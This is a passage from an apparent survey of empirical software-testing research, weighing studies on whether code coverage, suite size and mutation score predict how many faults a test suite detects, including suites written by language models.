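Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five open-source Java programs: Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents; Closure, a JavaScript compiler; HSQLDB, a database; JFreeChart, a charting library; and Joda Time, which handles dates. Each program had between 80,000 and 724,000 lines of code and between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers.

From each program's tests, they drew 1,000 random suites at each size of 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tests, stopping when the program had too few tests. This produced 31,000 suites. They measured each suite's statement coverage, branch coverage and a stricter measure similar to MC/DC. They also ran the suites on each program's mutants, which numbered between 9,552 and 50,302.

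When suite size was ignored, the correlation between coverage and mutation score (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Fixing the size always lowered the correlation. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, and from 0.85 to about zero for Joda Time. The three types of coverage ranked the suites in almost the same order, which explains why the stricter types were no more informative.

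The experiment's design explains much of the high correlation found when size is ignored. Joda Time has suites of seven sizes, so the two suites differ in size in about six-sevenths of all pairs. If the larger suite always had both higher coverage and a higher score, and coverage were uncorrelated with score among suites of equal size, τ would be 6/7, or 0.86. The table compares this size-only value with the measured τ for statement coverage.

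| Program | Suite sizes | τ from size alone | Measured τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 6 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Closure | 7 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| HSQLDB | 5 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| JFreeChart | 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Joda Time | 7 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Pairs of suites with different sizes can contribute at most the size-only value to the correlation, so anything above it must come from same-size pairs. For Apache POI, the excess is about 0.11 and only one-sixth of the pairs have equal sizes, so τ within those pairs must average at least about 0.6. The same calculation gives a similar minimum for Closure and about 0.45 for JFreeChart. The suite with higher coverage was therefore also more effective in at least roughly 80% of same-size pairs for Apache POI and Closure, and in over 70% for JFreeChart. For HSQLDB and Joda Time, size could account for nearly all of the measured correlation.

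Inozemtseva and Holmes describe the fixed-size correlations as low (below 0.4) to moderate (0.4 to 0.7). These cutoffs are rather strict for τ, which is usually smaller than the Pearson correlation for the same data. For two jointly normal measures, a Pearson correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a τ of only about 0.5.

An earlier experiment with different tools had a similar result. In the master's thesis *Predicting Test Suite Effectiveness for Java Programs*, Inozemtseva drew 5,000 to 7,000 random suites from each of four of the same programs. Block coverage had a low correlation with effectiveness once size was fixed. Both experiments used random subsets of existing suites, and in the later one these rarely reached very high coverage, so the experiments could have missed a relationship that appears only near 100%.

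### Raw and normalized scores

Inozemtseva and Holmes calculated effectiveness in two ways. The *raw* score is the ordinary mutation score. The *normalized* score is the number of mutants the suite detects divided by the number it covers, meaning those in lines it runs.

In their example, suite A has 50% coverage and detects 80% of the mutants it covers, while suite B has 60% coverage and detects 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly over the code, A detects 40% of all mutants and B detects 42%. B has the higher raw score because it runs more code, even though A tests the code it runs more thoroughly and so has the higher normalized score.

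The two scores are related by a simple formula:

detected / all = (covered / all) × (detected / covered).

The left side is the raw score, and the last fraction is the normalized score. The middle fraction is the share of mutants that the suite covers. When mutants are spread evenly, this share is close to statement coverage, so normalizing divides out almost exactly what coverage measures.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), a web page about the paper of the same title by Gopinath and colleagues, argues that the lack of correlation is a tautology for this reason. A later post on the same site, *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?*, gives the hypothetical example of perfect tests that detect every mutant they cover. Each suite's normalized score would then be 1, whatever its coverage, so there would be no correlation,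 even though a suite that covered twice as many mutants would detect twice as many.

The thought experiment shows that the normalized score is a poor measure of how many of a program's faults a suite detects. But the result is not true by definition, because suites that run more code could also test that code more thoroughly. In fact, with suite size ignored, τ between statement coverage and the normalized score ranged from 0.50 to 0.83 for four of the five programs. For HSQLDB it was −0.35, because the suites with higher coverage ran a lot of code in which they detected few mutants.

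The finding of low correlations depends heavily on normalization. At a fixed size, the correlations were generally low for the normalized score and moderate for the raw score. The raw score is the relevant one for predicting how many faults a suite will detect, and its correlations show that coverage often provides some information beyond size. The post overstates the role of normalization by saying that the correlation dropped only for the normalized score. Fixing the size lowered the correlation for both scores, and for Joda Time both correlations fell to about zero.

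### Mutants that no test detected

Inozemtseva and Holmes could not inspect tens of thousands of surviving mutants by hand, so they assumed that any mutant the program's full suite missed was equivalent. This removed 35% of the mutants for Apache POI, 21% for JFreeChart, 11% for Closure and Joda Time, and 0.4% for HSQLDB.

Many of these mutants were probably not equivalent. Apache POI's full suite runs only 67% of the statements, so it could not have detected a mutant in the rest. Under this assumption, the surviving `>=` mutant in the first delivery function would count as equivalent, and the score of tests A and B would rise from 67% to 100%.

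The assumption inflates every raw score but doesn't change the raw correlations. Every suite for a program is a subset of the full suite, so none can detect a mutant that the full suite misses. Removing those mutants multiplies all the raw scores for that program by the same number, which leaves their order and τ unchanged. Removing them can change the order of the normalized scores, because some suites cover more of the removed mutants than others.

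The raw results therefore show how well coverage predicts which subset detects more of the mutants that the full suite detects. They provide no evidence about faults that the full suite misses, which are the ones a developer still has to worry about when the suite passes.

### One suite from each project

Gopinath and colleagues presented their study at the same 2014 conference and reached a much more favorable conclusion about coverage. They argued that developers rarely choose between several suites for one program and usually want to know whether the one they have is good enough.

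Gopinath and colleagues therefore compared projects instead of subsets. They started with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which 729 had tests. Many of those failed to build, had failing tests or took more than an hour to analyze, which left 232 projects with usable figures for both statement coverage and mutation score. Each project's whole developer-written suite provided one data point. They then repeated the comparison with suites generated by Randoop, a random test generator. The table shows τ between each type of coverage and the mutation score.

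| Coverage | Developers' suites | Randoop's suites |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Branch | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Block | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Path | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Statement coverage was the best predictor of mutation score for both kinds of suite. With developers' suites, it put about 91% of project pairs in the right order. The best-fitting line predicted a mutation score of 0.87 times the statement coverage, or about 70% for a project with 80% coverage.

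Gopinath and colleagues also report an R² of 0.94 for this line, which normally means that the line accounts for 94% of the variation in mutation scores. That figure is misleading here because they forced the line through zero, reasoning that a suite that runs nothing detects nothing. The reported R² therefore measures how much better the line predicts than a guess of zero for every project, which is much easier to beat than a guess of the average score. The τ of 0.82 does not have this problem and is still high.

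Statement coverage succeeds because longer programs have proportionally more mutants, so a suite that runs a share *c* of the statements covers about the same share of the mutants. If the suite detects most of the mutants it covers, its mutation score will be close to *c*. Branch coverage ignores how much code each branch contains. Suppose one branch of an `if` has one statement and the other has nine. A test of either branch achieves 50% branch coverage of that `if`, but a test of the longer one covers about nine times as many mutants.

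The same arithmetic that weakened the normalized results strengthens these. A suite's raw score cannot exceed the share of mutants it covers, so a project with 20% coverage is almost certain to have a low score. This limit matters less once coverage is high. Among the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage, τ for developers' suites fell to 0.46 for statement coverage and 0.36 for branch coverage. Coverage was therefore much better at separating poorly tested projects from well-tested ones than at ranking the well-tested ones.

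Gopinath and colleagues measured suite size in lines of test code and left it out of their main model because it closely tracked project size. When they used it instead of project size, it mattered only for branch coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes objected that the model already included coverage, which is related to suite size, and that a model can't reliably separate the effects of two related variables. A given suite size also means different things in different projects, since 100 tests might cover all of a small library and very little of a large database.

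### Choosing a suite and judging a suite

The two studies are compatible because one compares suites of the same size for a single program, while the other compares suites from different projects. If two random sets of 300 tests for Joda Time differ in coverage, the one with higher coverage is hardly more likely to detect more mutants. But a project with 90% coverage almost certainly has a higher mutation score than one with 30%. Coverage can therefore be very useful to a developer who wants to know whether a suite is badly incomplete, but it may be of little use to a researcher choosing between similar suites for one program.

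Neither result shows what will happen if a team raises its coverage. Projects with high coverage may have more careful developers, who also choose better inputs and write stronger assertions. So a team that adds tests only to run more lines might gain less than the comparison between projects suggests.

Groce and colleagues turned this distinction into two hypotheses. The *strong coverage hypothesis* holds that coverage correlates at least moderately with the detection of real faults, and that no trivial factor such as size explains the correlation. The *weak coverage hypothesis* limits this claim to suites produced by different people or methods. Under the weak hypothesis, the correlation may come from an underlying cause, such as a more skilled tester, that improves both coverage and fault detection.

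The weak hypothesis does not apply to random subsets of a single suite. The same developers wrote all the tests, so subsets of equal size differ mainly by chance, and Groce and colleagues doubt that anyone needs to choose between them in practice. Chen and colleagues later criticized the statistics of fixed-size comparisons as well. The findings of Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* also fit the weak hypothesis. Suite size barely mattered, and coverage was more informative for comparing tests from different language models than for comparing suites from the same model.

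## Whether suite size should be held fixed

Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of equal size to separate the effect of coverage from that of size. In 2020 Chen and colleagues argued against this practice. Chen's co-authors included Holmes and Rahul Gopinath, whose comparison of whole projects had favored coverage. They maintain that the number of tests is not a confounding variable and that experiments should not manipulate it directly. Whether they are right depends mostly on why some suites are larger than others.

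### Two reasons for a larger suite

Suppose two teams test similar programs:

| Team | Tests | Coverage | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 10 |
| B | 150 | 80% | 14 |

Team B may have had a bigger budget, which paid for 50 more tests that ran more code and detected more faults. The number of tests is then a *confounder*, a common cause that makes coverage and detection rise together even if neither affects the other. But perhaps team B's manager demanded 80% coverage, and the team wrote 50 more tests to reach it. In that case the number of tests is a *mediator*, a step through which the demand for coverage affects fault detection.

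If size is a confounder, researchers should hold it fixed to find out whether coverage makes a difference among suites with the same number of tests. If size is a mediator, holding it fixed gives the wrong answer to a manager who wants to know whether a coverage target helps. The target led team B to write 50 more tests and detect four more faults, but a comparison of equal-sized suites leaves out the benefit of those extra tests.

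Epidemiologists call this mistake *overadjustment*. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, explain that adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it. If the whole effect passes through the mediator, the adjusted estimate is zero. The estimate can also have the wrong sign. For example, a coverage target might lead developers to write many more tests but slightly weaker ones. The full suite could then detect more faults, but a comparison at equal size would reflect only the weaker tests and make the target look harmful.

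The data alone can't settle which explanation is right. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect*, point out that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and that only conceptual arguments can tell them apart. Chen and colleagues add a third possibility, in which neither size nor coverage is a confounder, and developers who want effective tests and follow good practice end up with more tests, higher coverage and better detection. They also accept that the correlation could be lower at a fixed size if size were a confounder. So they have shown that nobody has established confounding, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that size is not a confounder.

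In experiments with random subsets, researchers choose a suite size, such as 300 tests, and then draw that many. Size therefore influences both coverage and fault detection and can't be a result of either, so it makes sense to hold it fixed when comparing those subsets. When a developer instead adds tests until coverage reaches a target, the target helps determine the size, so a result about random subsets may not apply to that developer's suite.

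### The number of tests as a measure

Chen and colleagues also object that developers write tests to try out a new feature, expose a defect or reach uncovered code, not to produce a particular number of tests. Nobody could tell them whether a given program needs 10 tests or 1,000. The blog post *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* similarly argues that budgets usually limit the time for writing or running tests, rather than the number of tests.

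The number of tests also depends on how developers package them. They can combine many checks into one test or split them up without changing the effort involved or what the suite detects. The same blog post gives the example of copying every test in a suite, which doubles its size without changing its coverage or effectiveness. Developers can also make an existing test run more code and detect more faults without changing the count. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that developers testing for a known defect were as likely to strengthen an existing test as to add a new one.

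Test generators don't draw independent random tests either. Randoop builds longer tests from valid ones it has already produced, and EvoSuite evolves whole suites, searching for tests that reach uncovered code. Drawing tests uniformly at random from a finished pool therefore doesn't reflect how people or tools build suites.

These are good reasons to avoid counting tests, but researchers still need to account for the time and effort a suite takes. A suite that detects twice as many faults but takes a hundred times as long to write is not obviously better. Chen and colleagues recommend accounting for this directly, for example by measuring how long the tests take to run or by giving each test generator the same amount of time.

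### Separating two closely related variables

Even if size could be measured perfectly, holding it fixed would leave little variation in coverage, because the two usually rise together. If size determined coverage completely, all suites of a given size would have the same coverage, and no correlation between coverage and fault detection could be measured among them.

The usual formula for adjusting a correlation shows how delicate the result can be. Let *r*_cd be the correlation between coverage and detection, *r*_cs the correlation between coverage and size, and *r*_ds the correlation between detection and size. The *partial correlation* between coverage and detection, after adjusting for size, is

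(*r*_cd − *r*_cs · *r*_ds) / √((1 − *r*_cs²)(1 − *r*_ds²)).

Suppose *r*_cs is 0.9 and *r*_ds is 0.8. The partial correlation is then 0.31 if *r*_cd is 0.80, 0.11 if it is 0.75, and −0.08 if it is 0.70. A small change in *r*_cd can therefore make coverage look moderately useful, useless or slightly harmful.

Chen and colleagues consider it meaningless to ask which of two such variables explains fault detection. They prefer to measure how much coverage improves a prediction that already uses size, which is close to what Namin and Andrews did in 2009. The formula's sensitivity is less of a problem for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who drew 1,000 suites at each size and could estimate each correlation directly and quite precisely. Their correlations are harder to interpret, because coverage may vary much less among random suites of one size than among the suites developers would consider.

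### Real faults at a fixed size

The same dispute arose over mutation scores. In 2014, Just and colleagues found that mutation score correlated strongly with the detection of real faults. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues repeated the comparison with suite size fixed. They used 231 faults from Defects4J and 68 from four C programs. For each fault, they combined the developers' tests with automatically generated ones into a large pool, then drew 10,000 random suites at each of 20 sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the pool. They also drew 10,000 suites of mixed sizes, up to 20% of the pool.

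Among suites of mixed sizes, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. When all suites were the same size, the correlations were only about 0.05 to 0.20. Papadakis and colleagues concluded that size was a confounder that accounted for a major part of the association.

They also found that mutation scores were useful at a fixed suite size. For 138 of the Defects4J faults and 59 of the C faults, suites with scores in the top tenth were significantly more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. For these faults, the chance of detection was higher by an average of 11 percentage points for Defects4J and 46 for the C programs.

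A weak correlation can accompany a useful difference in fault detection. Suppose 900 of 1,000 equal-sized suites detect a fault, including all 100 of those with the highest scores. A suite picked at random has a 10% chance of missing the fault, while one picked from the top tenth is certain to detect it. Yet the correlation between being in the top tenth and detecting the fault is only 0.11.

### A ceiling on the correlation

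The correlation in that example is low partly because so few suites miss the fault. A suite either detects a single fault or misses it, but its mutation score or coverage can take many values, so the points can't all lie on a straight line and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation can't reach 1. This holds even if every suite above a certain score detects the fault and every suite below that score misses it.

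Chen and colleagues give a formula for the highest possible correlation when the scores follow a normal distribution:

*r*_max = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is the share of suites that detect the fault, and *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. If half the suites detect the fault, *z* is 0 and the ceiling is about 0.80. The ceiling falls to about 0.58 if 10% or 90% detect it, and to about 0.27 if 1% or 99% do. A correlation of 0.27 would usually be labelled weak, even though it is the highest possible in that last case.

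Papadakis and colleagues often worked close to these extremes. At 11 of their 20 sizes, most of the Defects4J faults had a detection rate below 10% or above 90%. One example is Closure-100, a fault in the Closure compiler. Its pool has 6,068 tests, of which 23 detect the fault. A random suite of *n* tests misses the fault only if all *n* come from the other 6,045, which has probability

C(6045, *n*) / C(6068, *n*),

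where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A suite with 10% of the pool contains 607 tests and misses the fault about 9% of the time. So *p* is 0.91 and the ceiling is 0.56.

The table shows the results of both formulas for four suite sizes, with the ceiling next to the correlation that Chen and colleagues observed between mutation score and fault detection.

| Suite size (share of pool) | Chance of detection | Ceiling | Observed correlation | Observed ÷ ceiling |
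|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 59% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 55% |
| 15% | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 55% |

The observed correlation falls by almost three-quarters as the suites grow, but it stays at a little over half of the ceiling. It falls because larger suites leave fewer misses to predict, not because mutation scores become less informative.

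However, the ceiling does not fully explain the weaker correlation when size is fixed. Among suites of mixed sizes, the correlation for Closure-100 was 0.70, and 78% of the suites detected the fault, which gives a ceiling of about 0.71. The correlation was close to its ceiling when sizes varied but well below it when size was fixed, so size seems to explain part of the association for this fault. The comparison is rough because scores from suites of mixed sizes are unlikely to follow a normal distribution.

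The opposite happened with Lang-51, a fault that only one test in its pool detects. Its correlation was between 0.57 and 0.70 at the four fixed sizes but only 0.39 among suites of mixed sizes. Chen and colleagues argue that if size were a confounder, fixing it should lower the correlation for every fault. Lang-51 is evidence against a general claim about confounding, but size could still be a confounder for other faults. For suites with 5% of the pool, the observed correlation of 0.57 was above the formula's ceiling of 0.47, so the formula's assumption that scores are normally distributed can't hold there. One possible reason is that the one test that detects the fault also detects many mutants that other tests miss, which would split the suites into two groups.

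Because the ceiling varies so much, averaging correlations over many faults can be misleading. At a suite size of 10% of the pool, 15% of the 231 faults had a ceiling below 0.1. Including those faults pulls the average toward zero, however informative the scores are. Chen and colleagues do not recommend correcting for this by dividing each correlation by its ceiling, because the true ceiling depends on the exact distribution of scores and the corrected figure has no statistical guarantee.

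This argument concerns single faults, so it weakens the conclusion of Papadakis and colleagues. It does not apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, because their mutation scores could take many values and they relied mainly on Kendall's tau. Both experiments are open to the objection that random subsets of a fixed size do not resemble suites that anyone would write.

### Tests selected to raise coverage

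Chen and colleagues therefore tried a different experiment, in which coverage determines which tests go into a suite. They used the 231 Defects4J faults and the developers' own tests. For each fault, they drew tests in random order, kept a test only if it covered something new, and stopped when the suite had the same coverage as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times per fault and, at every step, calculated the probability that a random suite of the same size would detect the fault.

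On average, tests selected for coverage were more likely to detect the fault than the same number of random tests. Until they reached full coverage, they were also at least as good at detecting it as tests selected to detect more mutants. Size can't explain these results, because the suites compared had equal numbers of tests. The experiment also addresses the manager's question more directly than a correlation does, because it shows what happens when someone uses coverage as a goal.

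Part of the advantage may still come from test size. A test that runs a whole program is more likely to cover something new than a test of one short function, so this procedure favors large tests. A large test counts as one test, just as a small one does, which is the problem Chen and colleagues see in counting tests. Defects4J may also favor coverage in this experiment, because developers often write the test that exposes a fault after discovering the fault, and so would not have that test to select while the fault was unknown. If the test runs code that the older tests don't, selection by coverage will tend to include it.

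The same experiment shows the problem with treating full coverage as sufficient. The whole pool detected every fault, but reduced suites with the same coverage detected substantially fewer. The first delivery function, which failed only on an order of 50, shows why. If someone draws tests with the inputs 20, 50 and 80 in random order and keeps only those that add statement coverage, they keep the 50 only if it comes first, because either of the other inputs already covers every statement it runs. The reduced suite therefore detects the fault only one time in three.

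Suites reduced in the same way but with the mutation score held constant mostly kept their ability to detect the faults. They were also much larger, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the mutants had helped or only the extra tests. They compared three ways of choosing the same number of tests:

- selecting for mutants from the start;
- selecting for coverage, then starting again with a new set of tests each time coverage was complete;
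- selecting for coverage until it was complete, then for mutants.

At every step, the last method was the most likely to detect the fault. Coverage was thus a good guide for choosing the first tests, but mutants were a better guide than another round of coverage for choosing further ones.

### Suites written by language models

Zhao and colleagues repeated both disputed experiments with tests written by language models. They used 318 methods from Defects4J, each with a real bug and a corrected version. They ran eleven models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 model settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite from the correct version of every method and another from the buggy version, producing 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests. A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the correct version and failed on the buggy one.

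The number of tests had little to do with the results. For suites written from correct code, its correlation with the mutation score was about 0.03 when Zhao and colleagues pooled all the models. Across the 13 settings, the correlation between the number of tests and the share of bugs detected was around 0.4, which is not statistically significant with so few points. Average branch coverage correlated more strongly with the detection of real bugs, at 0.86. This was as high as the correlation for the mutation score and higher than the 0.62 for statement coverage.

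Zhao and colleagues then fixed suite size by keeping 3, 5 or 10 random tests for each method. The table shows the correlation between branch coverage and bug detection across the 13 settings, calculated in two ways. The first averages coverage across methods, so each method counts equally. The second adds up all the branches, so long methods count more.

| Tests kept per method | Each method counts equally | Each branch counts equally |
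|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.35 |

When each method counts equally, fixing the suite size makes almost no difference except with only three tests. When each branch counts equally, the correlations are much lower and none is statistically significant. A few long methods can dominate the calculation that weights branches equally, which is a reason to prefer weighting methods equally, but the figure of 0.86 depends on this choice.

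Thirteen points is also a small sample. If the points were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.86 would run from about 0.59 to 0.96. The real uncertainty is larger because they are not fully independent: two models appear twice, and several others come from the same developers. The finding about size is also uncertain, since a correlation of 0.4 from 13 points is compatible with both no relationship and a strong one.

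As with the comparison between projects, the link between coverage and fault detection across models doesn't show that coverage itself helps. A more capable model may reach more branches and also write better assertions, and fixing the number of tests doesn't remove model capability as a confounder.

Zhao and colleagues found that the correlation between coverage and bug detection within a single model was typically below 0.2. Their experiment compared different things from the fixed-size experiment of Inozemtseva and Holmes, although the results seem to agree. They repeatedly drew 100 methods at random, together with their suites, and checked whether the draws with higher coverage also had more detected bugs. When they kept all the tests, each model had only one suite per correct method, so two draws from the same model differed only in the methods they contained. The weak correlation means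 that a model's bugs were not much easier to detect in the methods it covered well. It is little evidence of whether a second suite with higher coverage for the same method would have been better at detecting bugs.

This sampling also helps explain why size mattered so little. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew between 3 and 3,000 tests from one pool, so their larger suites almost certainly tested more of the program. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model writes each of its suites for a single method, and that a longer suite may only mean that the method has more behavior to check. Twenty tests of a complicated method are therefore not necessarily more thorough than five tests of a simple one.

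Al-Ahmad and colleagues compared suites for 100 Python classes and found that larger suites had somewhat lower mutation scores, with a correlation of −0.31. Again, complicated classes may need more tests and still be harder to test well. Coverage was also of little use for comparing models, because the median suite had 100% line and branch coverage for every combination of model and prompt. When almost every suite has full coverage, coverage varies too little to predict much, and the correlation between line coverage and mutation score was only 0.11.

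All the favorable results from Zhao and colleagues come from tests that models wrote when given correct code. When the models were given the buggy version, the link between coverage and bug detection was weak everywhere, including across models. Covering more of the buggy code doesn't help if the tests expect its wrong behavior. For example, one bug was in a method that should treat two pieces of text as equal if they have the same characters, even if the program stores them as different types. The buggy version treated them as unequal. A model wrote a test expecting "unequal" when given this version and "equal" when given the correct one.

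### What each side has shown

The fixed-size experiments show that anyone who reports a correlation across subsets of different sizes needs to say how much of it comes from size. The critics have shown that a low correlation at a fixed size doesn't mean that raising coverage is useless, and that for a single fault the correlation may be low for purely mathematical reasons. Their selection experiment is better evidence than these correlations of whether coverage is a useful goal, at least for choosing among existing tests.

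The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both compared suites with equal numbers of tests, but they differ over how to build those suites. Neither side has tested what happens when people write new tests. An experiment could give developers the same amount of time, ask only some of them to raise coverage, and count the real faults that each group detects. The number of tests could then vary, as it does in ordinary work, while the time spent on them stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues call for this general kind of experiment on developers, with the assumed causes and effects stated in advance.

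## Coverage and the detection of real faults

The best-known correlations between coverage and effectiveness come from experiments with mutants, which may be simpler and easier to detect than programmers' own mistakes. *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?* (Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX, of which only 21% were simple faults.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examines how often mutants can stand in for real faults, using the 357 faults in the original Defects4J collection. Of these faults, 73% were coupled to mutants of the usual kinds, and another 10% would require new or stronger kinds of mutant. The remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants, which Just and colleagues consider an inherent limit of mutation analysis.

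Real faults are much harder to obtain than artificial ones. A mutation tool can produce tens of thousands of faults for a single program. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and kept only the 357 that they could compile, reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated edits. Studies of real faults therefore have far less data. They usually measure only whether a suite detects one known fault.

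### The last ten percent of coverage

In *An experimental comparison of the effectiveness of branch testing and data flow testing*, Frankl and Weiss (1993) used nine small Pascal programs, each with one existing error. For each program, they generated a large pool of tests, checked every output and drew many random suites from the pool. They recorded each suite's coverage and whether it detected the error. Only four of the nine programs showed a strong relationship between detection and the share of definition-use pairs covered, and the relationship was far from linear.

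In another early study, Foreman and Zweben applied a stricter standard to 30 real faults from the development of TeX. They counted a criterion as effective against a fault only if every test suite satisfying it would detect the fault. All-uses coverage guaranteed detection of 13 of the 30 faults, and branch coverage guaranteed detection of 11 of those 13.

The most detailed figures from this period come from a 1994 experiment that Hutchins, Foster and colleagues reported in *Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria*. Ten people planted 130 artificial faults by hand in seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines, making the faults resemble mistakes they had seen in practice. Testers wrote between 1,067 and 5,548 tests per program. For each fault and each of two coverage measures, the researchers built about 5,000 suites by drawing tests at random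 and keeping those that raised coverage.

One measure was a strict form of branch coverage that also counts the outcomes of individual conditions. The other was the share of definition-use pairs covered. The table shows the average results for 106 of the faults.

| Coverage | Tests (branch) | Detection (branch) | Tests (definition-use) | Detection (definition-use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91–93% | 7.6 | 28% | 7.9 | 20% |
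| 93–95% | 8.5 | 31% | 9.1 | 25% |
| 95–97% | 9.7 | 35% | 11.3 | 33% |
| 97–99% | 11.2 | 41% | 14.2 | 42% |
| 99–100% | 12.6 | 46% | 17.4 | 51% |

Over this range, detection rose by about two-thirds for branch coverage and more than doubled for definition-use coverage. The suites also grew, but that does not explain the whole increase. At 99–100% coverage, suites chosen for branch coverage detected faults 75% more often than random suites of the same size, and those chosen for definition-use coverage detected them 79% more often. Random suites would have needed about 160% more tests to detect faults as often. Still, about half of the suites with nearly full coverage missed the fault.

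The detection rates depend heavily on which faults the researchers kept. They dropped more than 55 faults that too few tests detected and more than 113 that too many detected. The averages also leave out 24 faults that suites of every kind rarely detected. Ahmed and colleagues object that such a selection can't show how easy planted faults are to detect in general.

Frankl and Iakounenko (1998), in *Further Empirical Studies of Test Effectiveness*, moved to larger programs and real faults. They tested eight versions, each with more than 10,000 lines of C, of a program that the European Space Agency used to configure antennas. In every version, the chance of detecting the fault rose sharply at very high branch or all-uses coverage, but the size of the increase varied a lot and such high coverage was difficult to reach.

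One likely reason for the late rise is that the last goals a suite reaches need unusual inputs. In a program with 100 branches, for example, almost any suite might cover the same 90. If the fault is in one of the other ten, a suite with 90% coverage can't reach it, one with 95% has an even chance of reaching it, and one with 100% is certain to reach it. If the fault is in the easy 90, covering the other ten helps only by adding tests. Because Hutchins and colleagues excluded faults that many tests detected, their sample probably contained more faults in rarely executed code, which would make the rise steeper.

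Their experiment also offers some evidence about writing new tests to raise coverage. The testers first wrote tests from their understanding of each program, then added others for code that too few tests had exercised. For 73 of the 130 faults, an added test was more than twice as likely to detect the fault as an initial one. However, this comparison may favor the added tests, because the testers wrote some of them after examining the faulty versions, to cover those versions thoroughly too.

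### Faults from bug-fix histories

Just and colleagues examined the tests that developers wrote when fixing bugs. They built 480 pairs of test suites from the Defects4J projects. The suites in each pair differed by a single new or strengthened test, which exposed the fault.

Adding that test increased statement coverage in 222 pairs and left it unchanged in the other 258. In those 258 pairs, the old suite already ran every statement that the new test ran. The developers needed a different input or a stronger assertion, which they could not have learned from a statement coverage report. The older suites already had high coverage of the classes that contained the faults, which left little room for an increase. Just and colleagues also found that mutation score correlated with the detection of real faults more strongly than statement coverage did.

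Kochhar, Thung and Lo (2015), in *Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness*, obtained more favorable results for coverage with two large Java programs, the web request library HTTPClient and the JavaScript engine Rhino. For each bug, they ran Randoop on the fixed version for five minutes to generate tests. They then drew five smaller suites from these tests, each containing 0.2% to 10% of the total, and ran them all on the buggy version.

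| | HTTPClient | Rhino |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs | 67 | 92 |
| Average line coverage of the largest suites | 37% | 27% |
| Correlation of detection with statement coverage | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Correlation of detection with branch coverage | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Correlation of detection with number of tests | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Kochhar, Thung and Lo did not hold suite size fixed, so the correlation between coverage and fault detection may reflect the effect of having more tests. In HTTPClient, the number of tests predicted detection better than coverage did. In Rhino it appears to be a much worse predictor, but the comparison is not quite fair because this type of correlation measures how well a straight line fits. The largest suites had about 4,000 tests and the next largest about 400, so if detection levels off as tests are added, a straight line will fit the number of tests poorly. The experiment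 also provides no evidence about high coverage, since even the largest suites left most of the code unexecuted.

The results of such experiments also depend on which version of the program researchers measure coverage on. Consider `fee_b`, in which the programmer forgot that orders of 990 or more get free delivery. Its only decision checks for an order of 0, so the inputs 0 and 20 give full branch coverage and miss the fault. The corrected version has a second decision, `if total >= 990`, and the same two inputs cover only three of its four branch outcomes. Any suite with full branch coverage of the corrected version must include an order of at least 990, which detects the fault. A researcher who measures coverage on the corrected version would therefore conclude that full branch coverage always detects this fault, even though a developer, who has only the faulty version, could reach full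 coverage and miss it.

In 2017 Titcheu Chekam and colleagues used the term *clean program assumption* for the belief that it doesn't matter whether coverage is measured on the faulty or the fixed program. They found that the assumption does not always hold and measured coverage on the faulty programs. As in earlier experiments, fault detection improved substantially only once coverage was fairly high, so the threshold was not just a result of the small programs or planted faults in those experiments. Mutation testing detected more faults than statement or branch coverage. Hutchins and colleagues had also measured coverage on the faulty versions, as had Kochhar, Thung and Lo, whereas Just and colleagues calculated mutation scores on the fixed ones.

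### Coverage and later defects

Other researchers measure the coverage of code that is already in use and count the defects that people later find in it. This avoids artificial suites, but the count depends on more than the tests:

later defects = faults before testing × share the tests miss × share that people later find.

Good tests reduce the second factor. But if developers test risky code more heavily, high coverage will often accompany a high first factor, and the two effects can cancel out. The invented figures below show how this could happen in a project with 100 core files and 100 minor ones.

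| Files | Tested files | Defects per tested file | Untested files | Defects per untested file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 80 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| Minor | 20 | 0.5 | 80 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 3.3 | 100 | 2.0 |

Testing prevents a third of the defects in core files and half of those in minor files. Yet the average tested file has more defects than the average untested one, because most tested files are core files, which have more defects to begin with. Coverage can also look more effective than it is, for example if careful developers write more tests and also make fewer mistakes.

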